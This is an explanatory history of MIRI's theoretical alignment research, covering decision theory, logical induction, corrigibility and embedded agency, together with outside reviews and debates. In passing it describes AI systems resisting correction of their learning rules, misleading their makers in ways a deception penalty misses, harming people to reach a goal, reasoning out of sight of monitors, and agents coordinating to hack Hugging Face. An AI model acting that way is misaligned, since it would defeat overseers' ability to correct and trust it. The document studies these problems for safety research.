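An agent with a good model and a clear goal still has to work out what would happen if it took each of its possible actions. If it is a deterministic program in a deterministic world, it will take only one of them. To evaluate the others, it must suppose that a fixed algorithm outputs something other than its actual output. Soares and Fallenstein call this supposition a logical counterfactual.

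The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma. An agent and a copy of it each choose to cooperate or defect, without communicating. The agent's payoffs are:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

If the copy is perfect, the two always make the same choice, so either both get 3 or both get 1. Soares and Fallenstein ask what happens if the copy makes the same choice only 98% of the time.

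One way to answer is to treat the agent's choice as evidence of the copy's choice. This is evidential decision theory. If the agent cooperates, the copy probably does too:

- cooperate: 0.98 × 3 + 0.02 × 0 = 2.94
- defect: 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 5 = 1.08

Cooperating is much better than defecting here, and it would still be better if the copy were much less accurate. With a match rate of m, cooperating is worth 3m and defecting is worth m + 5(1 − m), or 5 − 4m. The two are equal when 7m = 5, so the agent should cooperate if the copy matches it more than 5/7 of the time, or about 71%.

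Causal decision theory, the standard theory among academics, gives the opposite answer. It counts only what an action causes. The agent's choice has no physical effect on the copy, so the copy cooperates with some probability p whatever the agent does. Cooperating is then worth 3p, and defecting is worth 5p + 1(1 − p), or 4p + 1. Since 4p + 1 is always larger than 3p, the agent defects. The match rate doesn't appear in the calculation, so raising it from 98% to 100% changes nothing. Two perfect copies that reason like this get 1 each, although they could have got 3 each by cooperating.

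The philosopher David Lewis accepted this result. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis 1979), each player chooses whether to take $1,000, and each gets $1,000,000 if the other leaves the $1,000 alone. The evidential calculation favours leaving it if the players' choices match more than 50.05% of the time, so even a very poor copy is enough. But Lewis would take the $1,000 however alike the players were, because his choice doesn't affect whether he gets the million, and taking the $1,000 always leaves him that much better off.

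Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, agree with him about one case. If someone can reprogram the agent after the copying but before the game, they should make it defect, because the copy will stay as it was. But someone who writes the program before the copying should make it cooperate, which gets them a payoff of 3 instead of 1 in the table above. How to write the program is a question about design, whereas Lewis is asking what a person in the situation has most reason to do, so the two answers can differ without either being a mistake.

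### What a theory of counterfactuals would need

The evidential calculation gives the answer Soares and Fallenstein want here, but they reject it as a general method. They imagine an agent that owns shares in a company and sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal, which would cost the agent $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the agent perfectly. If there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent won't pay, the researcher sends a message that explains all this and asks for $100 million.

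An evidential reasoner that has received the message treats paying as evidence that there is no scandal. It would rather lose $100 million than $150 million, so it pays, although paying can't prevent a scandal. An agent disposed to pay loses about $100.2 million on average, since it almost always gets the message. An agent disposed to refuse loses only $0.6 million on average, all of it from the risk of a scandal.

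A good theory must therefore account for the connection between two runs of the same algorithm without treating every correlation as one. It must count a translation of the algorithm into another programming language as a copy, and it must also cover programs that are not copies but predict the agent fairly well, as its programmers might.

Logic alone does not supply this. Soares and Fallenstein consider a method that searches for proofs of statements such as "if the program chooses High, the payoff is 3", starting with the highest payoffs. Suppose High pays 3, Medium pays 2 and Low pays 1, and the program always chooses Low. One can prove that it never chooses Medium, and in ordinary logic a false supposition implies everything, so one can also prove that if it chooses Medium, the payoff is 3. The method may then select Medium as the best choice. The missing theory has to specify which facts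 change, and which stay fixed, when we suppose something logically impossible.

Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent inside the problem can't observe how the world would respond to a different agent. The question looks easy from outside because a person there can replace one agent with another. In 2019, Demski and Garrabrant still considered it open.

### Knowing the machine but not the answer

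An agent that reasons about its own algorithm, or about a world larger than itself, can't work out everything that follows from what it knows. Soares and Fallenstein describe a box with one chute where a ball goes in and two where it can come out. The box contains a Rube Goldberg machine, an absurdly complicated contraption that sends the ball to one of the exits. Ordinary probability theory can represent uncertainty about which machine is in the box, but it assumes that anyone who knows the machine knows where the ball will come out. A real reasoner could have the full plans and still not know, because tracing the ball's path takes too long. This is called logical uncertainty, and according to MIRI's *New report* (2015), most practical reasoning involves some of it.

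A solution would have to say what probabilities such a reasoner should assign, and Soares and Fallenstein divide the problem in two. The reasoner needs a way to handle possibilities that are actually impossible, such as the ball leaving by the wrong chute. Suppose it gives statement A a probability of 0.9 and statement B a probability of 0.2, and then finds a proof that A implies B. B must be at least as likely as A, so at least one probability has to change, though neither was obviously unreasonable before the reasoner found the proof. One suggestion was to allow any way of labelling statements true or false that looks consistent so far, and discard it when a contradiction turns up.

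The reasoner also needs starting probabilities. Marcus Hutter and colleagues had defined a set with attractive properties, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013 that no program can even approximate it. None of the other proposals seemed fully satisfactory. The problem was difficult partly because nobody knew which properties to ask for, or which of them a program could have together. Logical induction, which MIRI published in 2016, answered much of this question.

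Logical uncertainty also matters for trust in smarter successors, the subject that Soares and Fallenstein call Vingean reflection. Existing methods might show that a military drone obeys its rules of engagement. It would be much harder to check an AI general running a whole war, because it has far more freedom and will think of strategies that the checker has not. A solution would have to be consistent with the Vingean principle and still give one agent very high confidence in another. The Löbian obstacle is part of this problem.

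### Correction and values

The remaining two topics concern how people can direct an agent, assuming that it works. One is corrigibility, which requires an agent to reason about itself as unfinished and possibly flawed. Soares and Fallenstein explain why two simple proposals fail. The first is to make the agent uncertain about what is valuable and have it learn from people, but it would still resist changes to the rules by which it learns, even if those rules were mistaken. The second is to penalise deception, but a clever agent would look for ways to mislead its makers that the definition of deception didn't cover. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an agent with no incentive to deceive, and they proposed the shutdown problem as a small test case.

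They also considered limiting an agent's effects on the world. Such a limit is hard to state, because the agent's memory is part of the physical world, and anything the agent tells its programmers will influence what they do.

Value learning is the problem of getting an agent to acquire the goals that its operators intend. A system told to cure cancer might kidnap people for experiments. It might do this even if it understood that nobody wanted it to, just as humans use contraceptives even though they understand that evolution made sex pleasant because it leads to reproduction.

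The operators could train the agent on examples, labelling scenes of happy people as good and scenes of suffering as bad. But human-shaped machines with fixed smiles would fit the good examples too. The agent would have to notice that its training never distinguished people from such machines, and ask the operators which they meant. It would also need to judge which ambiguities matter, such as whether the smiling figures are human, and which don't, such as whether there is a breeze. Finally, it would need a model of its operators from which it could extract their preferences, even as the model became more accurate and represented them as part of the physical world. Soares and Fallenstein mostly left it to philosophers to say what to do when the operators themselves don't know what is right.

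### General questions chosen for a particular purpose

Most of this list would interest someone who cared only about making machines more intelligent, because every advanced agent has to predict a world that contains it and reason about calculations it has not finished. Soares and Fallenstein knew that the agenda struck some people as generic AI theory, and that a more intuitive list might have focused on constraining AI systems or teaching them values.

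MIRI's tests for choosing questions conflicted. Without a design to study, the tractable questions were mostly ones that any advanced system would raise, but the test of focus favoured questions specific to aligned systems. MIRI did not say how to weigh one test against another.

They conceded that their research could help people build intelligent systems in general, but argued that it would help even more with aligned ones, because anyone judging a practical system without knowing what it approximates must rely on intuition. They seem to have become a little more cautious about this. In December 2014 they wrote that the work would make aligned systems "drastically easier" to design, which they changed to "markedly easier" in the revised version. They also wrote originally that "the theory" must come first in safety-critical applications, but in the revision they called only for "certain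 theoretical insights".

They also argued that capability research might never answer these questions, because it might not need to. An agent that maximises its sensor readings could become extremely intelligent without anyone solving ontology identification, and causal decision theory might be good enough to build a powerful system. This is a good reason to expect capability researchers to neglect the questions, but it doesn't prove that an aligned system needs the answers.

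The case is strongest for ontology identification. If the operators label parts of the agent's world-model as good or bad, the labels may lose their meaning when the model changes, so value learning depends on solving or avoiding this problem. Logical uncertainty is harder to defend by the test of focus. Nearly every agent would benefit from estimating the results of long calculations, so mainstream AI researchers also had reasons to work on it.

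Soares and Fallenstein argue that an agent using causal decision theory would only partly improve its own decision theory. If it expects someone to copy it tomorrow, it will rewrite itself today to cooperate with the copy, because the copy will inherit the change. If someone has already copied it, it will see no benefit in the same rewrite, because it regards the copy's choice as independent of its own.

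This could leave the agent open to extortion. Suppose that a researcher has the agent's original code and a virus that would cost the agent and the researcher $150 million each. The agent can stop the virus by paying $100 million, and the researcher will release it only if the code shows that the agent will pay. The agent can rewrite itself so that it would refuse. A prediction based on the original code would take this rewrite into account, and the researcher would not release the virus. But the agent reasons that nothing it does now can affect what the old code shows, so it leaves itself unchanged and pays. The example supports their claim that a machine would not necessarily repair its own decision theory, but it depends on an unusually good predictor and doesn't show how often real systems will face anything like one.

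### Whether theory can come before capability

When the agenda appeared, one reader doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before the capabilities existed. He thought the two would have to develop together, and that a research plan might need revising if it did not at least follow work on capabilities. In his experience, even a primitive prototype was immensely valuable for thinking about safety.

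Soares agreed that a prototype of a generally intelligent system would be very useful. But none existed, it might be a long time before one did, and he thought it imprudent to neglect safety until then. Returning to chess, he said that a chess program is easier to write if you have a computer to run it on, but that Shannon's ideal solution was still a great advance on Poe's reasoning.

Another reader objected to the analogy itself. He described the human brain, the only general intelligence anyone had seen, as a collection of learned rules of thumb, with no algorithm for naturalized induction and no exact theory of counterfactuals. He questioned why anyone should suppose there was an ideal for it to approximate. He wanted MIRI to work with people already building general systems, such as the designers of CogPrime, an architecture that combines many specialised programs. He also gave bridges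 and aircraft as examples of technologies in which theory had needed experiment at every stage.

Soares accepted that one could probably reach general intelligence by piling up rules of thumb, as evolution had, but he expected the result to be very hard to align. He argued that anyone who knew how to build a reliable general intelligence with limited computing power should be able to explain how to build one with unlimited computing power, and that nobody could. AIXI was not such an explanation because it left the agenda's questions open. He did not think any existing architecture was close enough to general intelligence that safety work on it would be likely to matter later.

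The brain shows that a system can be intelligent without solving these problems. Soares and Fallenstein never denied this; their claim was about what people would need to know before they could trust such a system. They also accepted that part of this understanding must wait, since nobody can explain why a practical design works before it exists. The remaining dispute was whether theorists could state the problem correctly without a working system to show them which parts they had misunderstood. Shannon had stated the problem of computer chess without a working program, but he started with the known rules of the game.

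Soares and Fallenstein admitted that their work might turn out to be irrelevant, which they called a hazard of doing anything in advance. They thought it wiser to take that risk than to leave all the theory to the last minute. This argument for starting early applies equally to other alignment questions, and they called for a serious research effort whether or not it followed their list.

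## 2016 to 2017: One solved problem and the first outside reviews

In 2015, nobody had a good general account of what probabilities a reasoner should assign to mathematical statements it has not had time to check. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues supplied one in *Logical Induction* (2016). It is the clearest success of MIRI's 2014 agenda, although they called it only a partial solution.

Ordinary probability theory can't handle such statements, because it requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. This is a mathematical truth, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. Anyone who follows the rule must therefore be as sure of the digit as they are that 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit could do that only by luck.

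The usual argument for following the rules of probability is that if a person's betting odds break them, a bookmaker can sell that person a combination of bets that loses money whatever happens. But a bookmaker who knows a theorem that the person doesn't know can do the same, so by this standard, anyone who hasn't worked out all of mathematics is irrational. Garrabrant and colleagues kept this standard but limited the bookmaker's computing power.

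### Beliefs as market prices

Their reasoner runs a market in sentences. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents stands for a probability of 30%. Each day the reasoner sets its prices and has to buy or sell at them, while a slow process proves one theorem after another. A trader is a program that reads the past and present prices and produces orders. It is efficient if its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

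The market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit it by making unlimited profit while risking only a limited loss. Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and the proof arrives on day 10. A trader that buys one share a day has less than $5 at risk before the proof arrives, and gains 50 cents a day from then on. To meet the criterion, the reasoner has to raise the price toward $1.

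A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose the axioms can't settle either of two sentences, A and B, but do prove that at least one is true. Ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents cost $5. Once the proof appears, the shares are worth at least $10 in every remaining possibility. The prices of related sentences therefore have to be consistent with each other, even if no share ever pays out.

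The far digits of pi show what the criterion requires when a proof is a long way off. Each sentence in a series states that a certain digit of pi is a 7, and the digits are so far out that calculating one takes vastly longer than writing down its position. If the market kept pricing these sentences at 15 cents, a trader could sell a share, wait for the calculation to settle it, and then sell another. It would collect 15 cents each time and pay out $1 about one time in ten, for an average profit of 5 cents. If the price were 5 cents, it could make the same profit by buying. The prices of successive sentences must therefore approach 10 cents.

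This assumes that 7s turn up a tenth of the time and that no efficient trader can pick out places where they are more common. If a trader could, the prices would have to reflect its method. Once a particular digit has been calculated, the price of the sentence about it moves to $1 or $0.

### What the theorem guarantees

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that for any process that turns out theorems, some program sets prices that meet the criterion. Their proof constructs one:

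1. List every efficient trader, and give each a budget that limits its losses.
2. Combine them into a single large trader, giving less and less weight to traders further down the list. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the combined trader could too.
3. On day n, search for prices at which the combined trader gains at most 1/2ⁿ dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

The combined trader can gain at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which never exceeds $1. So it can't exploit the market, and neither can any trader on the list.

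The third step works only if such prices exist, and sentences about the market itself could rule them out. One such sentence is "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". If traders bought it at every price below 50 cents and sold it at every other price, they would not stop trading at any price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore allow only traders whose orders change continuously with the prices. Between a price at which such a trader buys and one at which it sells, there must be a price at which it does neither. For a series of sentences like the one above, the inductor's prices converge to 50 cents. The probability assignment that Christiano and others described in 2013 dealt with the same paradox in much the same way, but no program could compute it.

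Many other properties follow from the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted in a reasoner about logic. They designed their algorithm for just two of these, being computable and being hard to exploit, and then proved that it has ten of the others. For example, the price of any sentence settles in the long run, because otherwise a trader could buy low and sell high forever. These final prices obey the laws of probability.

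The inductor also learns patterns long before it receives the proofs. For example, a program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. Outputs can only be checked by running the program, which takes one day for the first output, 10 days for the second, 100 for the third, and a billion for the tenth. Yet for every n past some finite point, the inductor assigns a probability close to 1 by day n to the nth output being 0, 1 or 2, although it may not be able to predict which. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

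Logical inductors also have a property that bears on trust in successors. Roughly speaking, if a logical inductor supposes that it will later assign a sentence a probability above 95%, it assigns the sentence at least 95% under that supposition, even if its current probability for the sentence is low. It can therefore rely on its later beliefs without seeing the reasons for them, which the proof-based agents of 2013 could not do. But this is only trust in beliefs, and tiling also requires an agent to approve of what its successor will do.

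### What it costs and what it leaves out

Garrabrant and colleagues did not intend logical inductors for practical use, and they describe the running time of their algorithm as "abysmal". It is also impossible to write a program that calculates, for every theorem, how long a logical inductor will take to become nearly certain of it. Such a program would let people decide whether any given statement is provable, which no program can do in general. They could search for a proof while checking whether the statement's price was still too low after the calculated time. One of the two searches would always succeed, because the price of an unprovable statement never approaches $1.

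The guarantees also concern the long run. A logical inductor still meets the criterion if its prices are changed on any finite number of days, so it could price every claim about a far digit of pi at 90 cents for the first million days. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that an inductor's probability on any particular day is accurate. Garrabrant and colleagues compared their algorithm to Solomonoff's predictor, which no computer can run but which resembles practical methods that combine the forecasts of many experts. They thought a version with simple traders and a narrow subject might work well, but had not tested this.

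A logical inductor only forms beliefs. It doesn't choose actions, or even which questions to work on. Someone who wants to know whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, can't direct the inductor's computation to that question.

Choice also requires judgements about things that will not happen. In 1993, a mathematician could say that if Fermat's last theorem were false, there would be an elliptic curve of a kind that many believed impossible. Now that the theorem has been proved, ordinary logic allows anything to follow from its being false. A logical inductor probably has sensible beliefs about such a supposition before the proof arrives, but Garrabrant and colleagues could not guarantee it. An agent comparing its options faces the same difficulty with every action that its own algorithm will not take. Logical induction therefore answered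 the agenda's question about logical uncertainty but not its question about logical counterfactuals.

Later theorists have worked on some of these gaps. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) gives a criterion for agents that choose without knowing everything that follows from what they know. Each hypothesis pairs recommended actions with promised rewards. The agent must test each efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often, and follow those whose high promised rewards materialize. A computer with limited resources can meet this criterion. When several such agents play a game repeatedly, they can settle into any pattern of play that gives each of them at least what it could guarantee itself. These patterns include cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but also many worse outcomes.

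*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) examines the market idea. A bet on one digit of pi eventually pays out, but a bet that there are infinitely many pairs of primes two apart might not, since no amount of counting would settle it. The paper proves that two standard kinds of betting mechanism don't exist for a class of sentences that includes sufficiently complex ones of this sort. Its proposed replacement doesn't give people the usual incentive to bet until the price matches their own probability.

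A decade after the theorem, Levine's *Math for AI safety* (2026) suggests using logical induction for programs that read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. Such a program could be written to cooperate only if it proves that the other will, but it may run out of time before finding a proof. While it searches, a logical inductor would give it a probability that the other will cooperate. Demski similarly plans to model human and AI progress as two logical inductors. In all of these cases, logical induction or something like it models a reasoner with limited computing power, which is one of the uses that Garrabrant and colleagues expected.

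### MIRI's second agenda

Just before it published this result, MIRI moved half of its research effort to a new agenda, "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems", by Jessica Taylor, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch. MIRI announced the agenda in 2016 in *New paper*, where it also promised "a major breakthrough in logical uncertainty" in the coming weeks.

In the new agenda, MIRI took learning systems as given and asked how their builders can specify the right objective and how they can prevent harm if the objective is slightly wrong. MIRI explained that this work would help more if advanced AI arrived fairly soon and developed from existing machine learning. The 2014 agenda made no assumption about when or how advanced AI would arrive.

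Three of the eight problems are about keeping people involved in what a system does. A system might detect when its training examples don't settle a question, and ask a person. It might instead imitate what a person would do, or act in ways that help an overseer judge its work. MIRI expected asking alone to be too weak a safeguard and strict imitation to be too inefficient, so it was also interested in designs that let operators see why a system had chosen an action.

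The other five problems are about systems that people can't supervise closely. Suppose a cooking robot finds the fridge nearly empty and has to decide whether the cat is food. A robot that detects ambiguity would ask someone, while one with "conservative concepts" would assume that cats aren't food, since leaving out a possible ingredient does less harm than adding a wrong one. The remaining four problems are to define goals by the state of the world instead of by sensor readings, to limit side effects, to make a system stop once it has done well enough, and to remove its incentives to deceive people or compete with them for resources. MIRI hoped that several imperfect safeguards together would justify more confidence than any one alone.

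Ontology identification reappeared among the new problems, because a learning system also needs goals that refer to the world, so the split was not cleanly between theory and practice. MIRI contrasted its older agenda with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper led by Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, then at Google Brain. The older agenda started with the long-term problems that people understood least, since those seemed to need the most work and might change how researchers saw the rest. *Concrete Problems* started with those that were easiest to connect to current systems.

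### Open Philanthropy's review

Outsiders first examined the agenda closely in 2016, when Open Philanthropy, a funder of research on AI risk, was deciding whether to support MIRI. It asked MIRI for five of its best recent results. Four were about logical uncertainty and one about programs that reason about programs like themselves.

Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei) reviewed each of the first four papers. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also reviewed these papers. MIRI considered the fifth result, logical induction, its most impressive, but had not yet written it up and wanted to keep it confidential. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's programme on AI risk, reviewed it, after MIRI presented it to them in person.

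The reviewers generally found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, with one exception. A reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written the paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, which put a form of self-reference into a proof-checking program. Open Philanthropy compared the overall output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

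Open Philanthropy also judged that the agenda had little potential to reduce risks from AI, compared with other research it might fund. It called this judgement "particularly tentative". Its advisers mostly doubted that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, produced transformative AI within 20 years. Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most favourable.

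MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably not be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made real progress. If that is right, the reviews are weak evidence of how much progress MIRI had made, and better evidence that competent outsiders found it hard to see the value of the work. One critic of the process pointed out that all four advisers either had a background in machine learning or favoured approaches to alignment based on it. Someone replied that Christiano had begun by pursuing MIRI's approach, and that it was hard to name anyone outside MIRI who knew its work better.

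Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years but ultimately gave it $500,000. Its reasons for making the grant included its own uncertainty, MIRI's early work in drawing attention to alignment, and the chance that the machine-learning agenda would go better. MIRI (2016) described the grant as its largest to date and said that it would support both agendas.

A year later, Open Philanthropy (2017) granted $3.75 million over three years, mainly because an unnamed, outstanding machine-learning researcher had reviewed logical induction very positively. It was still sceptical, given most of its advisers' opinions, but was now more confident that the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable.

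### Dewey's case for the research and his doubts

Dewey had spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. In a personal assessment, Dewey (2017), in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, set out the most convincing argument he could find for HRAD:

1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and people will be unable to intervene in many plausible systems once they are capable enough.
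2. Designers who have no satisfying account of how an AI system should reason and decide will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes in an advanced system are likely to make it catastrophically misaligned.
4. So without such an account, catastrophe is likely, and the way to avoid it is to understand reasoning and decision-making deeply first.

The argument does not depend on any particular failure or item on MIRI's list. Dewey saw it as a case for basic science, which has often led to important discoveries nobody could have predicted. He agreed that AIXI and causal decision theory were unsatisfying, and that people should worry about any powerful system whose workings gave them no reason for confidence.

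He mainly doubted whether HRAD would apply to the systems people actually built. He could find no case of anyone using a complete set of axioms for reasoning to fix an AI system or design a better one. AIXI and Solomonoff induction had been available for years, but no one had used them this way. A practical system could only approximate the ideal, and the approximation might lose the properties that made the ideal attractive. One might be able to describe a neural network as an approximation to Solomonoff induction and still learn nothing about how the network could fail.

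He was also troubled that HRAD had so few supporters among AI researchers, while other topics MIRI had raised, such as correctable systems, had attracted several. He thought MIRI's unusual style and position outside universities might have put people off, since few philosophers had taken up its work on decision theory, which he considered a significant advance. But the reviewers had described the HRAD papers accurately and thoughtfully, so he doubted that poor communication was the whole explanation.

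Given these two doubts, Dewey thought there was about a 20% chance that HRAD would significantly help researchers build aligned AI in time, if it reached maturity and people did relatively little other alignment research. He lowered this to about 10% because a successful alternative approach would leave less for HRAD to do. He did not derive either number from a formula, and he expected some parts of his assessment to be mistaken.

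Dewey preferred the alternative of training AI systems to reason as people do, or in ways that people approve of, an idea he took largely from Christiano. A very harmful decision would then have to come from a series of steps that people had endorsed. A system could also learn to check with people in unfamiliar situations. It wouldn't need a perfect grasp of human values, because even a vague one is enough to work out that the user doesn't want to be killed. Dewey thought this approach suited current machine learning and was more likely to survive unforeseen problems. If a lack of theory turned out to matter, he expected some early failures to reveal it, although he accepted that the worst kinds of failure might appear only in very capable systems.

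A 10% chance was still enough for him to want some HRAD research to continue. Few others would pay for it, and he thought MIRI was about the right size to find out whether he was wrong.

### Soares and Christiano respond

Nate Soares thought Dewey had summarised the argument fairly well, but wanted to change the third step. He was concerned about early design choices that look small but later make the system very hard to align. He did not think that any trivial bug would cause a disaster, or that code had to be proved safe. He compared these choices to a decision in the early 1970s to have the programming language C mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of recording its length, which still causes security flaws decades later. He expected a careful team to fail most often in undramatic ways, such as building a system that did not work, or seeing that it was misaligned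 but being unable to fix it in time.

Soares also explained that MIRI chose logical uncertainty because any system that reasons about the physical world has to deal with it, and because people who understood how a system reasons would be better placed to direct that reasoning. MIRI had not chosen it to prevent one specific failure. He thought AIXI was a poor test of the value of theory because it mostly combined ideas that AI researchers already used. He considered Shannon, Turing and Bayes better precedents, since their work had given engineers tools and ways to justify their methods. This reply weakens Dewey's argument from precedent, but it also lowers the standard that HRAD has to meet, since a useful tool is much less than a complete account of how an AI system should reason.

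One commenter objected that Christiano's approach might seem better only because fewer people had looked for its flaws. Christiano replied that it was easier to criticise because it was more concrete, and that he was already writing code for it. He also said MIRI would face many of the same problems. A logical inductor or a Solomonoff predictor, like a neural network, can learn a rule that fits all the past data but fails disastrously in a new situation. He took this as a reason to focus on the difficulties both approaches shared and put less weight on decision theory, self-reference and logical uncertainty.

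Christiano proposed a chain of AI systems to reach abilities beyond human ones. A person spends an hour on a task and trains a system to do it in milliseconds. That system can then spend an hour on a harder task and train its own successor. One critic asked how these systems would compete with ones built without concern for safety if the human overseer forbade effective but dangerous methods. Another suspected that small errors would accumulate along the chain. This resembles Yudkowsky's worry about whether a goal would survive a thousand rewrites, except that in Christiano's proposal people and the systems they have trained do the checking.

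### How learning from human judgement has fared

Developers now routinely train language models on people's judgements of which answers are better, which is a simple form of Dewey's preferred approach. This supports his prediction that the approach would apply to early advanced systems.

But Dewey wanted people to be able to approve of a system's reasoning as well as its output. Levine reports that engineers often cannot understand the thinking of the current systems they build, except by reading the text the systems write while working through a problem. Safety monitoring therefore relies heavily on this text, but newer models can increasingly reason without writing it. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents took up a goal, set by another AI agent, of hacking Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Investigators relied on readable transcripts to find out what had happened.

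So the approach has produced useful systems, but not yet the confidence Dewey hoped for. This gives some support to Soares's expectation that designers would have to rely on guesswork without better theory, but it does not show that MIRI's list contained the missing theory. Levine also calls for new mathematics, including logical induction, but much of what he asks for concerns trained networks, specifically what a learned concept is and which of the many algorithms that fit the training data will be selected by training.

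## 2017 to 2019: Embedded agency and the dispute over decision theory

Dewey had looked for a route from MIRI's theoretical questions to the AI systems people would actually build, and thought there was only a small chance of one. MIRI's next account of the questions, Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency*, did not offer such a route. It was published as a series of posts in 2018 and as a paper in 2019. Demski and Garrabrant called it largely a reorganisation of the 2014 agenda. But the 2014 agenda had listed things that would be useful to know when aligning an AI system, while *Embedded Agency* began with a single puzzle: how can an agent that is part of the world reason and act at all?

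They divided the puzzle into four problems, based on how such an agent differs from someone playing a video game:

- Decision theory: no clean boundary separates the agent from its world, so it can't treat the world as a function that turns its choices into results.
- Embedded world-models: the agent is smaller than the world, so it can't store a complete model of it.
- Robust delegation: the agent can improve itself or build successors, and needs them to serve its goals.
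- Subsystem alignment: the agent consists of parts, which may work against each other.

Demski and Garrabrant stressed that these are aspects of one problem. For instance, a world much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, which makes it harder to say where the agent ends.

### Taking five dollars instead of ten

Suppose an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program and the program that runs its world, which pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent's program works like this:

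1. Search for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
2. If the search finds such a proof with x greater than y, take the $5.
3. Otherwise, take the $10.

This looks safe, because nobody would expect to find a proof that the $5 bill pays more. But consider the statement S: "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing". The agent can reason about S as follows:

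1. Suppose there is a proof of S that the search can find.
2. Then I will take the $5, because 5 is greater than 0.
3. I will get $5, so the first half of S is true.
4. I will not take the $10, so "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is also true, because a false supposition implies everything.
5. So if S has a proof, S is true.

By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove line 5 can also prove S. A proof of S therefore exists, and an agent that searches for long enough will find it and take the $5, so thinking for longer doesn't correct the mistake. What the agent has proved is true, but it is true that the agent gets nothing from the $10 bill only because it never takes that bill, and it never takes it because of this proof.

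In one of several repairs that Demski and Garrabrant consider, the agent looks for proofs about the payoffs, starting with the shortest, and acts on the first it finds. In this simple world it would take the $10, since it is easy to prove that each bill pays its face value. But if the world ran on a more complicated program that did the same thing, the misleading proof might be shorter.

Making the agent slightly uncertain about its own actions doesn't guarantee sensible beliefs either. Suppose a robot would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It might turn left only because it expects that turning right would go badly, since its circuits would be damaged.

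The agent could also learn by trying every action occasionally, but an action may have different results when it is a habit. Suppose the agent applies for a job as a security guard and the interviewer can read its code. A rare, random theft might go unpunished, so the agent could learn that stealing pays, even though a settled policy of stealing would cost it the job.

Demski and Garrabrant don't expect future AI systems to take the $5. People take the $10 without trouble, even when they know in advance that they will, so Demski and Garrabrant conclude that human decision-making involves something nobody has yet formalised.

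A card game shows a different difficulty. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she draws a low card, showing it reduces her loss to zero. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that any hidden card is high, so she will lose $1 half the time, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, Bob says one half and she loses 25 cents every time.

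An agent that uses updateless decision theory keeps even a low card hidden, because it follows the rule it would have chosen before the draw. However, this requires its earlier self to have foreseen every situation that might arise, which an agent smaller than its world can't do.

### Models that leave out the truth

Many guarantees about learning assume that the true world is one of the learner's hypotheses. When it isn't, the learner's beliefs may never settle. Suppose a predictor watches a fair coin but considers only two possibilities, that it lands heads 40% of the time or 60% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The predictor is about 98% sure that the coin favours heads whenever there have been ten more heads than tails, and equally sure that it favours tails whenever there have been ten more tails. Both will keep happening,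 however long it watches. Demski and Garrabrant list such endless swings among the risks for any agent that can't represent the true world.

The model is also part of the world it describes. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping an unfinished road while the builders read the map and deliberately build the road differently, so that no map can be accurate. Similarly, two agents that try to predict each other by running each other's programs will never finish. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano avoided this problem in 2015 with "reflective oracles", which answer at random when a definite answer would cause a contradiction. Agents with access to a reflective oracle can reason about each other as they would about anything else in the world, but they still need unlimited computing power.

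An agent that can't model every atom has to think in terms of larger things such as tables and chairs, and this affects its goals as well as its predictions. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that everything people value exists only in such high-level models, which is why people can keep their values when physicists revise their account of matter. They don't have a theory of how an agent should move between levels, or of what should happen to its values if the high-level model itself changes radically.

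### Delegation and Goodhart's law

An agent that delegates to a smarter successor must be able to trust it, and the successor must serve an agent that understands the world less well than it does. Demski and Garrabrant compare this second problem to helping a toddler get what it wants. The toddler's wishes may rest on ideas about the world that make no sense, and you could make it seem to want almost anything by choosing the right questions.

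If the first agent can't state its goal exactly, the successor will have to pursue a proxy for it. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once they optimise for the measure. David Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished four ways this happens.

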